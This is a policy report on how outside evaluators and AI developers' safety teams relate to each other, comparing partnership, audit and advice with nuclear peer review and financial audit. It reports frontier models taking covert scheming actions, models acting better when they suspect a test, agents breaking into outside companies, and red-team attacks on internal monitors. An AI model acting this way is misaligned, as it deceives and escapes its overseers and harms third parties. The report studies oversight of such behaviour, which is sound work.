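# How outside evaluators and AI developers' safety teams can work together: partnership, audit and advice

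## Who the two sides are, and the three ways they can be related

In this report, "developers" are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their own staff assess how dangerous a new model is and build protections against misuse and malfunction. Since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, some developers have also let outsiders check parts of that work. These outsiders are mostly nonprofits and research labs, but they also include two government institutes and, recently, a consultancy. The agreements differ a lot. One outsider gets six weeks with a handful of models, while another gets a desk and a company laptop. The labels used in announcements, such as "partner", "auditor" and "assessor", don't reliably show which kind of agreement an outsider has.

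### What each side does

An internal safety team spends much of its time measuring. Before a release, it tests the model for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer systems, and compares the results with thresholds the company wrote down in advance. OpenAI's August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models gives an example. Staff ran the capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound on what the models could do, and ran the tests for disallowed content at the lowest setting to match the way most people use the models. They judged that neither new model reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so they applied their existing GPT-5.6 safeguards.

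Internal staff also write the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic does this in risk reports, which assess how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. In a pilot report from summer 2025, which METR (2025) reviewed, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low though not negligible. Sabotage means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Internal teams also run the systems that monitor the company's AI agents for signs of misbehaviour. These agents are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

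When a developer does all of this in-house, the people who design the tests also grade the results, and their employer wants to release the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls the danger here "self-confirmation".

Outside evaluators do several jobs. Some run their own tests on a model, with methods the developer did not choose. Some check how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support the conclusion. Specialists in fields such as biology try the model on problems from their own work and score how much it helped. OpenAI lists these three as jobs outsiders have done since GPT-4. By 2026 there were at least two more: attacking a company's monitoring systems to see what goes undetected, and investigating incidents.

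The organisations that come up most often are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI agents can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, which is a model covertly working against the intentions of the people who built it.
- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that does AI safety research; one of its employees has worked with METR on attacking OpenAI's monitoring.
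- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviours such as manipulation and builds open tools for analysing what agents do.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is behind the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI used among its outside checks on GPT-5.
- The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models by agreement with developers. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes".

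### Five questions that tell the relationships apart

In a *partnership between equals*, both sides choose the questions, share the evidence and take joint responsibility for the work. An *audit* checks stated claims against set criteria and ends in an opinion that people outside the company can rely on. An *advisory review* is expert comment or testing that goes mainly to the developer, which decides what to do with it. These definitions are brief and can be read loosely, so it helps to ask the same five questions about any agreement.

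| | Partnership between equals | Audit | Advisory review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | Both sides, by agreement | The developer states its claims; someone has fixed the criteria beforehand | The developer |
| Who decides what may be seen? | Each side opens its evidence to the other | The auditor decides what the opinion needs, and qualifies or withholds it if the developer refuses | The developer |
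| Who pays? | Each side covers its own costs, or they split them | The developer, under rules that protect the auditor, or a public or pooled fund | The developer, or nobody |
| Who controls the report? | Both sign it | The auditor | The developer, though it may let the adviser publish |
| Who must act on it? | Both sides | The developer must answer it; regulators, customers and investors draw their own conclusions | Nobody; the developer chooses |

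Payment is the least useful way to tell the three relationships apart. An adviser may work for free and the company may pay an auditor, so a contract's payment terms do not settle which relationship it creates. The questions about the report and about who must act on it are more useful, because the answers show whom the work is for.

The outside review that OpenAI arranged for gpt-oss, its open-weight release, was close to purely advisory. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and the worry was that an attacker would do so. OpenAI's staff therefore trained the model toward harmful uses themselves, to estimate how capable somebody else could make it in biology or hacking. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked them to criticise the method instead. Over several weeks it sent them results and training details and collected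 their recommendations. It adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others, and METR published its own account of what it had recommended. OpenAI deserves credit for all of this, but even with the exchange published, the review was advice rather than an audit, because OpenAI had framed the question, chosen the material and kept the decision.

METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report is closer to an audit. Anthropic had made a definite claim and gave METR drafts with and without the passages it planned to redact, and METR published its judgment. But METR had no outside standard to judge the claim against, whereas an auditor of company accounts uses accounting rules that the company did not write. Anthropic had chosen both the claim, that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing to catastrophe, and the word "significant".

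Of the three relationships, partnership between equals is the hardest to find a real example of. In a 2025 post, OpenAI writes about its "external partners", but the contract excerpts printed beneath it call the outside party the "Supplier" and require it to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. This suggests that the word "partner" has been used for relationships that the contracts don't make equal, though it doesn't show that equal partnership is impossible.

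### What "embedded" means

Much of the argument in late 2026 has been about *embedded* evaluators, who work inside the developer for a time. Knowing that an evaluator is embedded doesn't answer any of the five questions.

Some of the confusion comes from the companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as people who will work inside AI companies "with access comparable to an employee's", which ties working on site to a level of access. The two do not always go together. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will work on site at OpenAI but will not have access comparable to an employee's.

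An embedded evaluator can be an adviser. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. Such findings are most immediately useful to the company, which has to fix the problems. An embedded evaluator can also be an examiner backed by the state. Anthropic compares its plan to bank supervision, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks to spot dangers before they reach the public. The bank does not pick those examiners, and they report to a regulator. Two research teams that share an office to write a joint paper would be embedded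 partners.

### From GPT-4 to the summer of 2026

Outside testing of this kind began informally. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early versions to a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit; the team became METR, a separate organisation, in December 2023. The team tested whether the model had abilities that would let it seek power. They could not fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), and they never had the version OpenAI later released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 documentation that a reliable judgment would need both fine-tuning and access to the released version.

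METR said in a 2024 statement that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described that work as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations". It was trying to correct many people's impression that it was the companies' inspector. Its reasons closely match the five questions. Everything was under a non-disclosure agreement, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. There was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a decision to release. It also had not had the access that a proper evaluation needs. METR added that it wanted formal arrangements and commitments on access, but did not yet have them.

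Governments got involved at about the same time. In November 2024 the US and UK institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test of a model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the testers looked at biology, cyber attacks and software work. The model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. The testers also found ways to get answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The US institute was working under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

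Access to models improved after that. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said the outside testers for its model o3 were METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the two government institutes. They received early checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training) and the final candidates for launch, which the GPT-4 testers had not received. For GPT-5, OpenAI let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This matters because a model may deliberately do badly on a test, and its reasoning may be the only place this shows.

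Meanwhile, outside evaluation was shifting from models to the companies that develop them. METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before launch is not an adequate way to manage risk, because developers use models internally first and a model can be dangerous before its release. It began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed developers rather than individual models. Participating companies shared models and information, and METR examined whether AI agents working inside those companies could set up a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence by what harm the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether safeguards would stop them. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of what the companies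 are launching.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and that disclosures of similar behaviour followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. They started with two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

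### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment for his company that day.

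OpenAI and Anthropic both used strong wording on access. Mother Jones quotes Altman's commitment as "employee-like access", while NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) has him promising "employee level" access. Six days later, Anthropic's phrase was access "comparable to an employee's". Outsiders can check OpenAI's promise under either wording by asking what an employee on its safety staff can open and whom that person is free to talk to.

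The pledges were fairly clear about what evaluators may see, one of the five questions, but left editorial control of the reports to negotiation. Anthropic wrote on 18 September that embedded evaluators would be able to report incidents and verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, but that there were not yet standards for how they should report their findings or what information they should have. That month, both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

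### The two programmes in outline

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR. The team has six members, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and studies the company's risks, incidents and practices.

METR's team is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions. The highest tier adds the employee-like access. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has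 also signed up the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developer intends. Anthropic is paying Accenture for this work (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Talks with Hugging Face were at an early stage.

Judged by the five questions, SecureBio's review looks like advice, at least until its terms change. The METR arrangement is more like an audit, since Anthropic cannot veto the results, but no third party has set the criteria for it.

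METR's case also shows why the labels should be applied to each piece of work rather than to an organisation, since METR has worked with Anthropic in several ways. In the autumn of 2026 it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, and had six people embedded at the company. One of the reviews, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, drew on about eleven weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this review was separate from the embedded programme. According to Clubic, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing.

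OpenAI followed a month later, on 16 November, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors, each with its own topic.

Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developer: that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This is the most audit-like of the four assignments, because the claims exist before the work starts and each could turn out to be false. The work is due to result in two published reports.

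METR is to carry out two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (a run is a continuous stretch of training, in this case by reward), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR would "independently set assessment priorities" within it, according to OpenAI, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the second, METR would test OpenAI's monitoring, though the two had reached only a preliminary agreement on this. The test would follow an exercise that METR reported in October, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitors.

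Transluce announced its part three days before OpenAI did. Starting in early December, its staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a trick instead of doing the task. Both organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire's role is advisory, although OpenAI announced it under the same heading as Apollo's test of four claims. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, and its researchers will help to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's findings. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", but he was glad of it because he thinks the company needs the help.

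Mowshowitz was more critical of the programme as a whole. He welcomed the choice of partners but noted that OpenAI had presented the assessments as a way to meet its White House Accord commitments, without mentioning Altman's pledge of 12 September. That pledge was stronger, and he thought the pilots did not meet it.

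## The case for voluntary partnership between equals

OpenAI signed its November agreements voluntarily, as Mowshowitz pointed out, and people who favour partnership think this is a good sign. They argue that the hardest questions in AI safety are unsolved research problems, and that researchers make more progress on these when they trust each other than when one side has to extract documents from the other.

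The argument starts from how little anyone knows about testing AI models for danger. An auditor needs criteria, and many of the worst risks have none that experts accept. No test, for example, reliably shows whether a model is scheming. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues at Anthropic describe the science of alignment evaluations as "new and far from mature". They note that companies like theirs do much of this research internally and publish it late or not at all. They also think designing test scenarios involves too many choices for any single team to explore.

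Employees and outsiders each have something the other lacks. Employees know how they trained a model, which tools it expects and what the monitoring systems record. An outsider could spend weeks working this out, or get it wrong. But employees share assumptions with the colleagues who built the model, and they often have a release date to meet. An outsider is more likely to ask whether a good result comes from a flaw in the test. The two sides may need to work together for a long time. Apollo Research argued in October 2026 that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to check claims about scheming.

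Supporters also think that cooperation based on trust is faster than compulsion. A company that has to answer an inspector has good reason to send every question through its lawyers and disclose only what the rules require, whereas one that wants an outsider's help can show unfinished work and let its engineers talk. METR (2025) planned its risk assessments on this basis, writing that it would "partner with AI companies". In its early 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But nobody has compared this with compulsory access of the same depth, so the claim about speed rests mostly on how well the voluntary work has gone.

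### A joint study of covert behaviour

The clearest example of joint research is Apollo and OpenAI's 2025 study of scheming. Scheming is hard to measure directly because it depends on what a model is hiding. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, the researchers therefore looked for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. They saw such actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

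They then tried to train it away. OpenAI taught o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of written principles, including a rule against covert actions, before acting. The researchers tested the retrained models in more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%.

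A developer that only wanted a good number could have stopped there, but the researchers went on to ask whether the models were behaving well because they recognised the tests. They found evidence that this was part of the reason. A model took fewer covert actions when they made it more aware that it might be in a test, and more when they made it less aware. A few serious failures also remained. The training probably helped, but perhaps less than the fall to 0.4% suggests.

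Neither organisation could probably have done this alone. Apollo could not retrain OpenAI's models, but it had experience of testing for scheming, including on OpenAI's earlier model o1. Researchers from both organisations co-wrote the paper, which brings the study closer to a partnership between equals than most outside testing. They were equals only in the research, though, and OpenAI still decided whether to use the method in its products.

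### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Two developers are more evenly matched than a developer and a small nonprofit. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both used the API, the interface through which outside programmers use a model, and each relaxed some of its filters so that the tests could run. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies shared their results with each other to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings, then published separate reports on 27 August.

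Much of Anthropic's evidence came from an automated auditor, a version of Claude that made up unusual situations and held long conversations with the model under test. For its misuse scores, Anthropic used about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

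OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). On questions that tested whether a model invents facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but invented facts more often.

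Two problems in the exercise support the claim that outsiders need employees' knowledge. In many tests, Anthropic ran OpenAI's models through software built for Claude, and this software handled tools in a way that was unfamiliar to those models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, and Bowman and colleagues think the software was almost certainly the reason. Another test measured whether a model could do a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic could not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns in that test, which may have made o3 and o4-mini look less capable than they were. An OpenAI engineer working with Anthropic's team could probably have helped with both problems.

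Some evidence also supports the claim that employees need outsiders' doubts. OpenAI wrote that many of Anthropic's tests matched its own research agenda but that some explored less conventional subjects, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative.

Such testing has not become routine. Bowman and colleagues expected it to stay a small part of their work because it takes so much organising, and they thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better. The companies later came close to a deal to do more, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* reports that they and their lawyers had discussed terms earlier in 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the agreement would have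 been legally binding and would have barred both companies from keeping each other's data.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic completed the deal before OpenAI's security incidents that summer, and the terms excluded unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. That exclusion is a large gap if METR is right that models can be dangerous while only the developer's own staff are using them. A company is probably less willing to show its unreleased models to a rival than to any other outsider, so evenly matched partners may also see less than other evaluators would.

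### Working with government institutes

A government institute doesn't sell a competing model. Early work by the US and UK institutes included testing particular models before launch, as in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* from NIST (the US standards agency that houses CAISI). By mid-2025, OpenAI was working with both institutes more continuously.

In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Early access let CAISI's team learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After more analysis, which a team with less time might have skipped, it combined them with a different kind of attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problems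 within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

The UK institute's work lasted longer. The institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without certain guardrails. It also let them read the reasoning of the models it uses as safety monitors, and switched off some defences so they could attack the others separately. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, and the testers attacked them again.

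OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can achieve more than one-off pre-release tests. By its account, the UK institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. NIST also credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". These participants were describing their own project, so their accounts may be somewhat too favorable. But the repair within a day is a specific claim, and it's hard to imagine a company going through so many rounds of attack and repair with an inspector it was trying to keep out.

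The institutes were not OpenAI's equals in every respect. OpenAI decided what to hand over, and because the agreements were voluntary, they gave neither institute the power to order a change. But each side got something it wanted. The UK AI Security Institute says such work is meant to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure.

### Three weeks inside Anthropic and OpenAI

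Placements in 2026 brought nonprofit researchers closer to employees' daily work. METR's David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered questions and commented on his work throughout. The exercise also produced material for later use, including records of agents carrying out covert attacks.

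OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documentation and speak to some of the technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA.

The researchers found new weaknesses during both placements. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR published its account. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it had in use, but the two nonprofits had not verified this. They had examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so their findings describe a system that has since changed.

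OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The two nonprofits had agreed to this. CNA reports that they also gave OpenAI the right to remove sensitive information and could not independently disclose what it had removed. They expected future evaluations to be more open. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said they had not meant the pilot to give the public a full view of OpenAI's monitoring.

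Escorts and company laptops seem like reasonable precautions, and they don't stop two groups from working as equals. The reporting terms are harder to square with equality, because OpenAI could cut material from the public summary and the researchers could not freely say what it had cut. Still, the placements look like a way to find problems with little staff time, since each took one or two people three weeks. They may also build relationships that help in an emergency. The same two nonprofits supplied the staff for the Hugging Face investigation, the subject of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

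### How nuclear operators review each other

American nuclear operators have reviewed each other's plants for more than forty years. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company that runs a commercial power reactor in the United States belongs to it.

Roughly every two years, an INPO team visits each plant for about two weeks. Some members are INPO staff, and others work at other companies' plants, which INPO also reviews. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, interview people and compare what they see with written performance objectives. They discuss problems with the plant's managers during the visit. Afterwards INPO gives the company a confidential report and a rating from 1 (the best) to 5. The company sets out how it will correct the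 problems, and the next team checks whether it did.

Operators accept this partly because an accident at one plant would hurt all of them. Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from that idea. It also helps that the reviewers know the job and that INPO doesn't publish its reports, so managers can admit to problems without the press reporting them. INPO can't fine anyone, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers', and few want theirs to rank at the bottom.

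Operators are also under outside pressure to cooperate with INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. NRC staff can read INPO's evaluations. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. An operator could in theory leave INPO, but it would then have to explain itself to the NRC and find other insurance.

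The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much this backing matters. By Rees's account, INPO criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a severe assessment of its management, and the company's president and chairman soon left.

AI developers lack most of this. They do feel political pressure, since OpenAI linked its November agreements to the White House Accord and California sued the company at about the same time, as ITPro reported. But no American regulator licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, and AI developers have no counterpart to the nuclear insurer. They also compete more directly than the utilities that founded INPO. Most of those utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so a visiting engineer from another company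 was not much of a commercial threat. AI companies worry that even an evaluator's staff could carry secrets to a rival, according to CNA. INPO's closest counterpart in AI is the testing between OpenAI and Anthropic, which the two companies have struggled to extend.

### Can a partnership last, and can it stay honest?

A voluntary partner has little protection if the company loses interest. Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025, the month the joint results appeared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service when its programmers used Claude in building new GPT models. The dispute was commercial and both safety reports still came out, but another dispute could end the testing as well.

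A company can also disagree with a partner about what it promised and still keep the partnership. In December 2026 Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating one part of one model's training as the whole scope of Apollo's assessment. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

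Supporters of partnership can reply that this quarrel was public, and that a company that drops a well-known partner will have to explain why. Their reply would be stronger if a written agreement fixed the length of the work, listed the access in advance and let either side announce that the other had ended it early. Even so, the threat of embarrassment is much weaker than the backing INPO has, and some companies will accept a short period of bad publicity.

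The other worry is that friendly partners go easy on each other. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back, or who has come to like the developer's staff, may soften a finding or leave it out, even if the developer pays them nothing.

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic offers some reassurance. Anthropic published findings that two of OpenAI's most widely used models helped with dangerous requests and that its own models succeeded at subtle sabotage more often than OpenAI's did. OpenAI reported a test on which Claude beat its best model. Rivals have commercial reasons to look for each other's faults, which may offset any politeness between them, but a nonprofit that depends on a developer for access has no such reasons.

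How much softness matters also depends on what the partner produces. An attack on a monitoring system either works or it doesn't, and the company's engineers can try it themselves, so a friendly tester has little room to soften the result. A judgment about overall risk leaves much more room. After its placement at Anthropic, METR concluded that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. That may well be right, but a reader who hasn't seen the vulnerabilities has to rely on METR's judgment.

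## The case for audit

Almost everyone with a stake in a developer's safety claims is unable to check them. A hospital choosing a model, an insurer setting a premium and a minister drafting a bill can't see the training records, and most couldn't interpret them if they could. People who favour audit conclude that someone has to examine the records for these groups, and that this person should owe a duty to the public and not be the developer's colleague.

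In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write that nobody had detected the break-ins by Anthropic's models at the time, and argue that the public learned of both companies' failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This seems right for Anthropic's case but is a little too strong for OpenAI's, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed the attack.

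Publishing more would help only to a degree, because a full description of a safeguard also helps people who want to get around it. Some secrecy is therefore legitimate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and adds that careful developers are at a competitive disadvantage if customers can't distinguish them from careless ones, which can make the same claims while spending almost nothing on precautions.

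### What an audit consists of

An audit starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. In a financial audit, the claims are the company's accounts. An AI developer might claim, "We tested every new model for help with biological weapons before our staff began using it," which a single untested model would disprove. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to disprove.

An audit also needs criteria, the rules for deciding whether the claim is true. Somebody has to set them before the auditor sees the evidence, or both sides will be tempted to adjust them to fit it. Accountants use published standards and the concept of materiality, under which an error matters if it could change a reasonable reader's decision.

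The auditor then gathers evidence rather than simply accepting what the client offers. If a company says it has $10 million in the bank, the auditor checks the balance with the bank.

No auditor can check everything, so auditors have to state how much assurance their reports give. Accountants distinguish between "reasonable" assurance, which is high but short of certainty, and "limited" assurance, which follows from a lighter review. When giving limited assurance, the reviewer says only that they found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong.

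An audit ends in an opinion, and accountants use four kinds. The auditor accepts the claim in an unqualified opinion, accepts it with a stated exception in a qualified opinion, and rejects it in an adverse opinion. In a disclaimer, the auditor refuses to give an opinion because the evidence is inadequate.

The auditor also states the report's scope, which for an AI developer would include the models, dates and records examined. Readers need to know what the opinion covers, because an opinion on one model's training is not evidence about the next model.

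### How financial audit separates the auditor from the client

American law has required public companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. The company pays the auditor, but the auditor also owes a duty to investors. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Arthur Young* that this public responsibility goes beyond the auditor's relationship with the client.

Enron showed how badly an audit can fail when the auditor has a financial reason to please its client. The energy company went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. The paper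 also cites research on financial auditing that found such incentives bias auditors' findings in management's favour even where there is no fraud.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed the relationship in several ways:

- A committee of the board, made up of directors who take no other fees from the company, hires, pays and oversees the auditor. Before the Act, executives often did this, although the auditor was checking their work.
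- The auditor may not sell the same client certain other services, such as bookkeeping, designing its financial computer systems or running its internal audit. The committee has to approve most other services in advance.
- The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over after five years. The firm itself can stay.
- If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or takes a senior finance job there, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year.
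- Directors and executives may not mislead or pressure the auditor.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can discipline them.

The bar on other services is meant to keep auditors from judging their own work, as they would if they had designed a client's accounting system. AI evaluators could easily end up doing the same, for example by helping to build a monitoring system and then certifying it.

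Some evaluators have begun to write comparable rules. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Apollo Research takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under review. But these rules are voluntary, and nobody oversees AI evaluators as the PCAOB oversees accountants. Clients also still pay their auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley, so even a well-regulated audit keeps some of the conflict of interest that ruined Andersen.

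### Apollo's four claims

At the end of September 2026, Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, a design for embedded audits. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly on what they find. Apollo borrowed much of this from auditing in other high-stakes industries. The principles cover only the risk of people losing control of AI through scheming.

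Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) appeared a day later and set out the four claims that Apollo's OpenAI pilot now uses. The paper concerns whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo thinks developers must be able to make all four claims confidently to keep developing such models safely.

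The claims support each other. A model that does well in tests may be hiding something, so Apollo also wants to know whether training rewarded subversion. Finding no subversion during internal use is weak evidence if the monitors couldn't have recognised an attempt, so the fourth claim is about whether subversive reasoning would be detectable.

To check the claim about training, an auditor has to look at more than the finished model. In what Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment, the assessor examines checkpoints, the tasks and reward signals used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that tests of a final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

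The main advantage of this design is that an auditor can start from the developer's own statements, without waiting for the field to agree on a standard for "safe". But an audit of these four claims does not cover anything else, including whether the model could help somebody make a weapon. Apollo describes its principles as a minimal starting point.

### A proposal for auditing whole companies

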